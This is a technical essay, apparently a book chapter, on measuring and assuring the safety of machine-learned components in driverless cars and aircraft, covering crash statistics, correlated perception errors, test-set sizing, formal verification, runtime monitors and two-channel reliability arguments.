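The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes involving speeding, fatigue, worn brakes and alcohol. About 30 per cent of American road deaths occur in crashes with a drunk driver. A driverless car that beats the average may therefore still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver in a well-kept car. A city deciding whether driverless taxis will reduce injuries should compare them with whoever would otherwise be driving, while a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful friend needs a stricter comparison, with careful drivers only.

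Crash rates depend on the roads as well as the driver. Waymo chose mostly sunny cities, and its published comparison covers surface streets, where crashes per mile are more common than on freeways. Comparing those miles with an average for all roads would make Waymo look worse on injuries than it should. The bias is harder to judge for deaths, because the national rate includes fast rural roads, which are deadlier per mile than city streets. Waymo's researchers therefore restrict the human data to similar roads in the same counties. They also adjust for where the taxis drive within those counties, which tends to be in busy districts where people crash more often.

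No such adjustment can supply evidence about roads the cars have not used. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, and a hundred million miles of city driving are only indirect evidence of how its cars will respond to a stopped lorry when travelling at 65 miles an hour. The same caution applies to a first winter in a snowy city.

### Software updates and old miles

An airliner's design may stay much the same for decades, but driverless-car companies revise their software many times a year, and every car in a fleet runs the same program. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and minutes later a second Waymo hit the same truck. The software had incorrectly predicted how the truck would move. Waymo corrected it across the fleet. Human drivers lack this advantage because they do not all learn from one person's crash.

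Updates do not always work. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times. At least five of those incidents happened after Waymo made an update to fix the problem.

If miles driven before an update did not count, no company could build up a record. For a version that had driven 16 million miles without a death, the upper limit would be about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, fifteen times the human rate. Treating all versions as one program is also wrong, because it can hide a new fault. Suppose an update introduces a fault that kills someone once in 20 million miles, and the fleet drives two million miles a week. The first death would come after about ten weeks on average. Combined with the previous 127 million miles, it would give a rate of 0.7 per 100 million, below the human rate, even though the current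 software's rate is four times the human one.

Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues examined this problem in a 2020 paper on replacing a program with one that engineers believe to be better. Even an assessor who is certain that the new version is better cannot safely start from their beliefs about the old one. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be free of faults or to crash once in 100,000 miles. The new version has the same chance of being free of faults, but if it has a fault, it crashes only once in ten million miles. After a million miles without a crash, an assessor who used the old beliefs would put the probability of a fault at about 1 in 22,000. The correct figure is about 48 per cent, because a million miles would almost certainly expose the old fault but probably not the new one.

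How much of its earlier evidence a company can still use after an update depends on what it changed and how well it can show that the rest behaves as before. The company can also track fairly common events, such as injuries, separately for each version. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's table, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have about 12 injuries in eight weeks. With 80 per cent fewer injuries, it would have two or three. An update that eliminated Waymo's advantage over human drivers on injuries would probably become obvious within two months, but a similar change in the death rate could go unnoticed for years.

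## Measuring the error rate of a learned component

Crash and injury records reflect the performance of a whole car, including its brakes, maps and software. Engineers can also test one learned component separately, for example by giving the network that detects traffic lights thousands of images with known contents and counting its mistakes. They usually find enough mistakes to calculate an error rate. But that rate applies only to the mix of images in the test, and it may be a poor predictor of how often the whole system will fail.

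### Errors that developers expect

The behaviour of a learned component comes mainly from data, rather than from instructions written by developers as in ordinary software. Developers choose a family of functions with adjustable numbers, collect examples labelled with the right answers, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the examples. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes three sources of error in this process. The best function in the family may differ from the one the developers want. The examples are only a sample of what the component will encounter in use. The algorithm may stop before it finds the best fit. A component can therefore give wrong answers even if its code is correct.

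A trained network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so its errors are systematic, as Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Like ordinary software, the network has a failure rate only because its inputs vary.

In practice, flight software and learned components differ in how often they make errors. A flight program may go wrong once in millions of hours, while an image network may miss one object in ten and still be useful. Rushby's explanation of why regulators can accept flight software depends on confidence that it has no dangerous faults, and nobody could have that confidence in such a network. The network is also harder to correct, because developers can rewrite a faulty line of code but usually respond to a missed sign by retraining the network with similar examples added, which may change its outputs for other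 images.

### What the measured rate refers to

Developers test a network on examples that they kept out of its training, because it may have fitted the training examples too closely. They want to estimate its generalization error, which is its average error over all the inputs it will encounter, weighted by how often each occurs. If every answer is simply right or wrong, this is the probability of a wrong answer to the next random input:

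P(wrong) = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × (1 if the answer to x is wrong, 0 if it is right)

Nobody can calculate a learned component's exact error rate on camera images, because nobody can list every possible image or say how often each will occur. Testing gives an estimate, provided that the test images come from the same distribution as the images the component will process in service.

The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which a component is meant to work. For a network that detects signs at airports, it might include taxi speeds up to 30 knots, daylight, and dry or rainy weather. The error rate depends on how common each condition is, as well as on which conditions are permitted. Suppose the network misses 8 per cent of signs in dry weather and 30 per cent in rain. The same network then misses an average of 9.1 per cent at an airport where it rains 5 per cent of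 the time and 14.6 per cent where it rains 30 per cent of the time, although both airports are within the domain. Pai therefore wants developers to describe the frequencies of the inputs as well as their limits.

### A detector for runway signs

Pai's example, adapted from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A camera films the scene ahead, a neural network looks for the sign in each image, and a simple program confirms the sign once the network has found it often enough.

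Pilots are still supposed to look for the signs themselves, so a warning malfunction counts as a minor failure condition, with a probability target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai assumes that an average flight encounters two signs and so halves this to a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation with a sign present, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The system starts looking for a sign from 85 metres away. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds that a pilot needs to react and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The program examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more.

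Pai allows the network to miss a sign in at most 10 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of seven or more:

P(sign missed) = sum from k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result is a quarter of the target. A miss rate of 12.4 per cent per image would just meet the target, so the 10 per cent limit leaves some margin.

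The calculation leaves out false alarms. Confirming a sign after four detections instead of six would miss fewer signs but produce more warnings about signs that do not exist. Pai acknowledges that his requirements are too optimistic until he extends the method to cover false alarms.

This formula can produce very low failure rates from ordinary networks. If the network missed 2 per cent of images, the result would be 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the target for a catastrophic condition. A test with a few thousand images could roughly confirm the 2 per cent, but not that the misses are independent. The final figure depends on independence even more than the calculation for two flight-control channels did.

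### Misses that come together

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. If the paint has faded or the sun is directly behind the sign, the network may well miss it in all of them. Suppose this happens with one sign in ten, and the network finds the rest in every image. Its average miss rate is still 10 per cent per image, as Pai's requirement allows, but the system misses 10 per cent of signs, which is 500 times the target.

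A much milder dependence between misses is enough to put the system over its target. At the airport where it rains 5 per cent of the time, the network's average miss rate of 9.1 per cent is within the limit. Even if the network's misses are independent for a given weather condition, the system misses 3.9 per cent of signs in rain, or about 0.19 per cent of all signs, which is nearly ten times the target.

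An average miss rate of 10 per cent per image is compatible with a wide range of miss rates for the system. If the network misses each sign in one or two of its 12 images, the system never misses a sign. If the network misses some signs in exactly seven of their 12 images and the other signs in none, the system misses 17 per cent of signs.

Whether an error in one image makes an error in the next more likely depends on its cause. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) distinguish two cases in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. An error may be isolated and disappear when a single pixel changes, so the next image is no more likely than usual to produce one. An error may also occur because the aircraft is in conditions that were rare in the training data or are difficult, and such errors tend to continue from image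 to image. Cima and colleagues warn that a good average can hide poor performance in part of the operating domain, so they want developers to measure the error separately in different parts.

The same problem arises in cars. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a 2025 paper, describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The program that tracks objects loses the vehicle after the network misses it in nine consecutive images, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the network misses the vehicle in 10 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the probability of 14 misses in a row, starting at any given image, is 10⁻¹⁴. If each miss instead has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, while the average miss rate stays at 10 per cent, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5 per cent.

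In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall frequency of detection. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. A test that reports only the share of objects detected omits the length of these gaps.

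One response is to calculate the risk separately for each condition that makes errors cluster. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for driverless cars, treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent once it is raining or snowing. Engineers can then estimate the probability of a dangerous sequence in rain and combine it with the probabilities for other conditions, as in the airport example above. This gives the right answer only if nothing else links the errors. A faded sign in the rain is still faded in the next image, so engineers would have to treat faded signs as a separate condition too.

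### Is random behaviour the worst case?

Pai knows that successive images are not independent, but he argues that his requirements are valid anyway. A network with random errors falls between the best possible network, which is always right, and the worst, which is always wrong, so he calls requirements based on random errors the "tolerable worst-case". In his view, any network verified to meet the requirements will also meet the safety target, even if its errors are systematic.

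Verifying only the miss rate per image does not show that the system is safe. A network that misses one sign in ten in every image of it meets the 10 per cent limit exactly, but misses signs 500 times as often as the safety target allows. Random errors fall between perfect and hopeless performance, but so do many far more dangerous patterns of error with the same average miss rate.

Pai's argument is sounder if verification covers all ten of his requirements, as he intends. The first requirement limits missed signs to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, and a network that misses one sign in ten fails it. Pai also states that engineers must verify the component on correlated data, such as real image sequences, and must not use the binomial formula to do so. The 10 per cent limit then helps developers choose a network, much like the failure budget that an aircraft manufacturer gives a supplier, but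 only the test on sequences can show that the system is safe enough.

Another of Pai's requirements limits misses to 18.7 per cent of the images in a sequence, or at most two in 12. The bad network would also fail this requirement. But a network with independent misses at the permitted rate would exceed the limit in about 11 per cent of sequences, so applying the limit to every sequence would rule out the design it came from.

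### How many images a test needs

To decide how many test images to use, Pai relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about how far the average of a random sample can stray from the true average. For n independent images and a tolerance ε, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this probability down to δ, engineers therefore need

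n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses a tolerance of 0.012, half the difference between the 10 per cent he requires and the 12.4 per cent at which the system would only just meet its target. He sets δ to 1 in 1,000, so the test needs 26,393 images. If the network misses 10 per cent of them, engineers can be 99.9 per cent confident that its true miss rate is no more than 11.2 per cent.

He says he chose δ in proportion to the order of magnitude of the safety target. But δ is the chance that the test result is misleading, while the target limits how often the system misses a sign. A smaller δ makes the measurement more trustworthy but does not improve the network.

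The number of images required grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance requires four times as many. Hoeffding's inequality can require more images than necessary, because it allows for the most variable data possible. Pai suggests using the normal distribution instead where its assumptions hold. The table compares the two methods at 99.9 per cent confidence, assuming a miss rate near 10 per cent for the normal distribution.

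| Tolerance | Independent images, Hoeffding | Independent images, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 26,393 | 6,800 |
| 0.006 | 106,000 | 27,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.8 million | 970,000 |
| 0.0001 | 380 million | 97 million |

For very low error rates, the formula for failure-free tests requires far fewer images than either. Engineers can show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence from about 69,000 images, as long as the network misses none of them. Hoeffding's inequality requires thousands of times as many because it doesn't account for how little the measured rate varies between samples when the true rate is near zero.

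These numbers refer to independent images. A camera that takes ten images a second would record 26,393 in 44 minutes, but they might show only a few dozen signs. To get independent samples, engineers have to take one image from each of 26,393 separate encounters, spread over airports, seasons and times of day in the same proportions as in service.

With that many encounters, they could test the whole system directly. Showing that it misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 takes about 15,000 encounters without a miss at 95 per cent confidence, or 34,500 at 99.9 per cent. This is about as much work as measuring the miss rate per image, and it requires no assumption about how misses in successive images are related. However, a system with a true miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, would have only a roughly even chance of passing the 15,000-encounter test. The direct test is feasible only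 because a missed warning is a minor failure condition.

### Training data and conformal prediction

Hoeffding's inequality in this form applies to a network that developers chose before they looked at the test data. It does not justify Pai's suggestion that the same formula can also determine the size of the training set, because training selects the network that best fits those examples. A valid bound for the training set has to cover every network that training could have produced. For a network with a million 32-bit numbers, the simplest such bound would require about 77 billion examples at Pai's tolerance. Tighter bounds use further assumptions or properties of the trained network, but a separate test set avoids the problem.

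Developers can also spoil a test set by using it repeatedly. If they compare 100 networks on the same images and keep the best, the formula has to cover all 100, and the required number of images rises from 26,393 to about 42,000. This increase is manageable if they keep count of the networks. If they keep adjusting the network after each test, they may lose track of how many versions they have tried, and the measured error rate will probably be too low.

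Conformal prediction is a different way to get a guarantee from a limited sample. Suppose a network scores each image for how strongly it resembles a no-entry sign. Developers collect the scores for 999 images that contain the sign and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next image of a sign comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 1 per cent. The developers don't need to know how the scores are distributed or how the network works. Pai cites a 2024 paper by Scheerer and colleagues that uses conformal prediction to derive lower bounds on the reliability of neural networks.

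Conformal prediction does not improve the network, and a low threshold will let through more false alarms. The guarantee is an average over all signs. If fewer than one sign in 20 is faded, the network could miss 20 per cent of the faded signs and still meet the 1 per cent limit, provided it misses almost no others. Like the other methods, conformal prediction requires the next image to resemble the sample.

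### Estimating errors from the pattern of use

An ordinary test gives each image the same weight, so its result is misleading if developers collected equal numbers of common and rare situations. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use an operational profile, an estimate of how often each kind of input will occur in service. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the network is wrong in each cell by testing slightly altered inputs, and calculate

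P(wrong) = sum over all cells of P(input falls in the cell) × P(wrong in that cell)

In a demonstration of the method, a program sorts points in a square into two classes. The square is divided into 250 × 250 cells. The estimated error rate is 0.4891 per cent, with a 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.4899 per cent. An ordinary test of the same program gives an error rate of 1.8 per cent.

Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the program's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change its answer. But their rule for empty cells may also make the estimate too low. If a cell contains no data, they treat the program's most frequent answer there as correct, so the method counts no errors when the program is wrong throughout the cell. The results from two other sets of points fit this explanation. With sparse data, the estimate is 0.83 per cent and the ordinary test error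 is 8 per cent. With dense data, the figures are much closer, at 0.52 and 0.79 per cent.

The narrow upper bound accounts only for sampling uncertainty, not for the possibility that one of the method's assumptions is false, for example that the data represent real use, that every point in a cell has the same correct answer, or that errors in estimating different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues discuss these weaknesses. They concede that their rule for empty cells relies on a strong assumption if the program performs very badly in some regions, and they suggest having people label such cells.

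Images also have far too many possible cells to test. The researchers compress each 256 × 256-pixel colour image from a simulated underwater vehicle to eight numbers and estimate the profile from those. They then test the network around randomly selected images. A feature that the compression discards, such as a partly hidden edge, cannot affect the estimated profile even if it causes errors.

The method improves on a plain average mainly by keeping how often each situation occurs separate from how well the network performs in it. If an operator moves the vehicle to murkier water, engineers can update the frequencies without repeating every test, as long as they have already tested the network in such water.

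### Changing conditions and unfamiliar inputs

An error rate can also become outdated even if the network doesn't change. Airports may install brighter signs, an airline may start flying to a snowy city, or a mechanic may fit a camera with a slightly different lens. Pai notes that a miss rate stays constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable, and that engineers should consider how long that will be.

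If only the mix of familiar conditions changes, engineers can recalculate the error rate. If it rained 30 per cent of the time instead of 5, the sign detector described earlier would miss about 1.2 per cent of signs instead of 0.19. Engineers cannot make this calculation for snow if the test contained none.

Even a small share of completely unfamiliar signs can push the error rate above the target. If misses are independent, Pai's design misses 5 × 10⁻⁵ of ordinary signs, so it meets the target only if fewer than about 1 in 6,700 encounters involve a sign that the network cannot recognise at all. If 1 per cent of encounters involved such signs, the system would need some other means of recognising at least 98.5 per cent of them as unfamiliar and warning the crew.

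Recognising unfamiliar images is difficult because each image contains so many numbers. Cima and colleagues give the example of a 512 × 512 colour image, which has 786,432 values. Engineers can reduce an image to a few measurements, such as brightness and contrast, and check whether these fall within the range of the training data. An image outside that range is unusual, but one within it may still be unusual in some other way, since a sign with an unfamiliar symbol can have normal brightness.

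Adjusting the image may not help. A program can brighten a dark picture until its average brightness is normal, but the result may contain less information than a picture taken in good light. In one of the report's examples, a helicopter occupies one pixel of a 12-megapixel image, and no processing can recover details that the camera did not record.

Many networks also produce a confidence score with each answer. The scores are called calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 70 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time. According to Cima and colleagues, researchers found neural networks fairly well calibrated in 2005, but by 2017 this was no longer true of larger networks with newer training methods. Developers can correct the scores using additional data, but that correction, too, applies only to inputs like those in the data. A high score for an unfamiliar image is therefore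 weak evidence that the answer is right.

After the system enters service, engineers can compare new images with the old ones to look for a change in the distribution. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the operational profile continuously and using statistical methods that detect sudden changes. A rise in missed signs is harder to notice because the system produces no output when it misses one. Engineers would have to compare its detections with an airport map or have people review the recordings.

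### What a mathematical proof can cover

For some small networks, engineers can prove a property for every input in a given range instead of testing a sample. The best-known example is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its original design used a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

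In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that can check such networks. Each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we know which units are passing on their input, we can calculate the network's output with linear equations. The 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, far too many to check individually, but Reluplex can rule out large groups together. It either proves that no input in the range violates a property or finds one that does.

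Katz and colleagues proved that, within a specified range of distances, angles and speeds, most of the networks never give their best score to "no turn needed" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex also found an input that violated another property. Random testing might never have found that input, and no number of successful tests could have proved the first property. Later programs can check most of these properties much faster.

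These proofs do not show that aircraft using ACAS Xu will avoid each other, because each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment. Avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories, on how the aircraft respond, and on whether the measured distance and speed are right. Katz and colleagues also checked only a short list of the properties the system should have. Proofs of this kind usually assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds its results.

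For image networks, engineers can usually prove only that small changes to a particular image will not alter the answer. Dong and colleagues report that exact methods scale poorly as networks and images grow, and that the regions these methods can prove safe are normally smaller than the cells that Dong and colleagues use in their own method. Such a proof also does not show that the answer is right. They give the example of a classifier that is perfectly robust but useless because it calls every image a dog.

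Engineers can describe a dangerous situation for ACAS Xu in a few numbers, such as a distance below one limit and a closing speed above another. Nobody has a comparable definition of which combinations of 786,432 pixel values show a no-entry sign. Without one, engineers cannot state the property that the network finds every sign, so they have to use examples that people have labelled to estimate how often it does.

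## Building a safe system around a learned component

An aircraft can be safe even if one of its neural networks misses an object in one of every ten images, provided the design doesn't depend too heavily on that network. Engineers can treat its output as advice, restrict it to conditions it handles well, add a second channel that works differently, or have a simpler program check it and take over when necessary. In each case, part of the safety argument depends on a pilot, an operating limit or another program rather than the network, so engineers need evidence about that instead.

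### Asking less of the network

The runway-sign detector is advisory, so a missed warning is only a minor failure condition. This classification assumes that pilots keep looking for the signs themselves. If the system catches every sign for two years, a crew may look less carefully, and a miss could then have worse effects than the safety assessment allowed for. EASA warns that operators may trust the output of such systems too much or too little.

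Engineers can also narrow the operating domain. At the airport where it rains 5 per cent of the time, the detector misses about 0.19 per cent of signs, nearly all of them in rain. If the crew switches it off when it rains, it misses only about one in 86,000 of the remaining signs, assuming as before that misses are independent in a given kind of weather. But pilots then get no warnings in rain, when signs are hardest to see. The system also needs a way to recognise rain. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor with its own sensors for conditions known to degrade a network. Such a monitor helps only with conditions that engineers have identified and can measure.

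A second channel may add less protection than it appears to. One 2021 design for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu uses neural networks in most situations and a conventional lookup table where the networks perform poorly. Each channel works alone in its own part of the operating domain, so neither can back up the other. Fenn and colleagues therefore treat the design as a single channel for safety purposes, and the networks must meet the full assurance requirement. The design's main benefit is that the networks need less memory and power than a complete table.

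Conventional software can also correct a network's output. In one method for cars, a program enlarges the box that a network draws around each detected object. Its developers proved that, for the objects detected in their data, the enlarged box always contains the whole object. The proof does not cover objects that the network missed, because there is no box to enlarge.

The most ambitious arrangement is runtime assurance, which combines a monitor, a switch and a conventional fallback. Engineers develop all three to a stricter standard than the component they protect. Under existing aviation practice, the monitor might be Level A and a complex conventional function Level C. Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, citing an automatic system that compares a fighter aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls up if a crash is imminent.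 That system protects against mistakes by a human pilot rather than a neural network.

### From the camera to the brakes

A hypothetical airliner steers itself along a taxiway. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a program turns the nosewheel to correct the error. Ten times a second, a monitor compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, using satellite and inertial sensors instead of the camera images. If three readings in a row show the aircraft too far from the centreline, the monitor disconnects the network and applies the brakes.

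The aircraft can drift 7 metres sideways before a wheel leaves the pavement. If the network turns it 10 degrees off course at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots), it drifts sideways at 1.7 metres per second. The monitor has to act early enough for the aircraft to stop before it has drifted the full 7 metres.

| Stage | Time | Sideways distance |
|---|---|---|
| Three readings beyond the limit | 0.3 s | 0.5 m |
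| Disconnecting the network and applying the brakes | 0.5 s | 0.9 m |
| Braking to a stop at 3 m/s² | 3.3 s | 2.9 m |
| Allowance for error in the measured position | – | 1.0 m |
| Total | 4.1 s | 5.3 m |

The alarm limit can therefore be at most 1.7 metres from the centreline. If switching took one second longer, the aircraft would drift another 1.7 metres and the limit would fall to zero. At 20 degrees off course, the aircraft would leave the pavement even if the monitor reacted at the centreline, so the monitor must also check the heading or limit how sharply the network can steer.

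A tight limit causes false alarms. With a position error of 1 metre, an aircraft only 0.7 metres off the centreline could set off the alarm. Suppose this happens in one taxi operation in 100, while the network makes a dangerous turn in one in 1,000. About ten of every eleven stops would be unnecessary, and crews might start to ignore the system or switch it off. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms, but the aircraft might then stop too late. A better solution is to taxi more slowly, because at half the speed the limit could be 4.6 metres.

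The monitor can miss a danger because its program contains an error, or because nobody designed it to look for that danger. If a fuel truck is parked on the centreline, the aircraft can hit it without leaving the permitted path. Adding a camera and a second network to look for trucks would help, but the monitor would then have the same problem as the component it checks.

According to Fenn and colleagues, if the monitor, switch and fallback had to meet Level A, current practice would require developers to assure the learned function to at least Level C, detect all its failure conditions in all operating conditions, and show that none of those failures could disable the monitor. Engineers may be able to meet the last requirement by keeping the learned function and the monitor separate, but Fenn and colleagues doubt that the other two are feasible. Developers have no agreed equivalent of Level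 C for a network. Inputs unlike the training data are also hard to recognise, and many monitors designed to recognise them are themselves learned.

### When one channel may be perfect

Earlier sections showed that engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two software channels without evidence that the channels fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that engineers can multiply two different quantities instead when one channel is simple enough that it may have no dangerous faults.

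The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor.

Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The argument has three steps.

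1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design and is the same on every demand. If p_A is already known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

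P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The calculation would be wrong if 10⁻⁴ were B's failure rate. If both channels were imperfect and B failed on one demand in 10,000, A could fail on all of those demands too, and the system would then fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by assuming that the channels' failures overlap completely whenever B is imperfect, so their low figure comes entirely from the chance that B has no faults.

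This suits learned components well. A network could serve as channel A because the formula requires only its failure probability. Engineers can measure that by testing, without understanding how the network works or why it fails, if the test demands resemble those in service. Channel B must be something engineers could justifiably claim is perfect, so it cannot be another image network.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for a simple, formally verified channel, so the 10⁻⁴ in the example is at the optimistic end. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relax the requirement in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* from a perfect channel to a "quasi-perfect" one, whose failure probability is so small that it hardly matters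 in practice.

### Doubt and shared causes

The formula treats p_A and p_B as known, but engineers are uncertain about both, and the two uncertainties may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the project was equally likely to have been careful or careless. For a careful project, p_A would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ and p_B 2 × 10⁻⁵. For a careless one, both would be nine times as high. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, but the average of the products is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, because the two high values occur together.

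Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo propose one remedy, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This holds however the doubts are related, but 15 per cent is a lot of doubt for a safety-critical system.

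The larger problem is a mistake that affects both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement or a faulty shared sensor. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such causes:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

The proposed cautious value for C is 10⁻⁵, which is also the limit recommended for common-cause claims in British civil nuclear systems. With this value, the example gives 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷, or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Shared causes account for 99 per cent of this total, so halving the failure probability of either channel would barely change the total.

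Littlewood and Rushby give two interpretations of this. Either claims of extremely low failure rates deserve scepticism, or their own method is too crude, since C also has to account for any link between an assessor's doubts about the two channels. The first interpretation fits the accidents and incidents described earlier better, because in those cases a shared or overlooked cause repeatedly defeated redundancy that had seemed adequate.

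### Missed and false alarms in the formula

In a monitored design, unlike in the reactor example, the monitor cannot do the other channel's job. It can only raise an alarm, and something else must then make the system safe. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use separate formulas for the two ways monitoring can go wrong.

Rate of missed alarms ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

Rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2

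F_A is the failure rate of the main channel, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor can miss a failure. P_B2 is the probability that the monitor can raise a false alarm, and F_B2 is its false-alarm rate if it can. M₁ and M₂ account for whatever the two channels share.

In the taxiing example, the network makes a dangerous turn in one operation in 1,000. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss such turns, it misses a dangerous turn in at most about one operation in a million, plus any misses from shared causes. Littlewood and Rushby consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection a modest claim for a simple monitor.

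False alarms may need stronger evidence because the main channel no longer protects against them. Where a false alarm would be dangerous, P_B2 might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. But if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms at a rate of no more than about 10⁻³, a P_B2 of 10⁻³ gives the same result.

### Monitors that checked the wrong thing

On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled several times, and its main flight displays went blank for a time while the pilots struggled to regain control. One of the aircraft's monitors checked whether the data from an electronic link were physically plausible, and treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the link had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the displays.

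This monitor did exactly what its designers had specified. The fault was in using a high roll rate as evidence of a broken data link. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong standard for this kind of judgement. Even when a program implements a rule perfectly, the rule may indicate danger better in some situations than in others, so engineers have to measure how reliable the rule is.

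The opposite failure occurred on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could move fuel between tanks. The one judged healthier was in control, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel, but the warning computer suppressed that unit's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. The crew diverted and landed at Amsterdam.

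Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. A bad distribution appears long before an engine stops, and a false warning to the pilots does little harm. More generally, they want monitors to check safety conditions for the whole system rather than the detailed software requirements, because flight software usually meets its requirements even when those requirements are wrong.

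This remedy requires stating the dangerous condition in terms of something the aircraft can measure, such as fuel quantity, position or speed. But nobody can define "there is a no-entry sign ahead" in terms of pixel values. A monitor could compare the sign detector's output with an airport map, which would have to be up to date.

The system also needs a safe action to fall back on. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so the fallback must be able to fly it from whatever position the network has left it in. A normally safe manoeuvre can also sometimes cause harm. In San Francisco, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which is usually sensible after a collision.

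### Guarding the component or trusting it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares two approaches. In the dependability perspective, engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can assure conventionally. In the trustworthy perspective, they try to establish confidence in the learned component itself, for example through better training data, robustness tests and explanations of its outputs.

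Bloomfield and Rushby favour the first. Conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and they consider this infeasible for learned components. One of their examples is a geofence, a program that compares an unmanned aircraft's position with a stored boundary and intervenes before the aircraft crosses it. The geofence doesn't need a camera or any information about the learned component's goal. Engineers can check it thoroughly, and it keeps working when developers retrain the learned component.

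Guarding works less well when recognising the danger requires perception. A driverless car's guard has to locate other vehicles and pedestrians, and it may need a learned component to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems require both approaches. They look for ways to reduce trust in the guard's own perception, including diverse sensors, several layers of defence, and very narrow operating domains where engineers can examine performance more closely.

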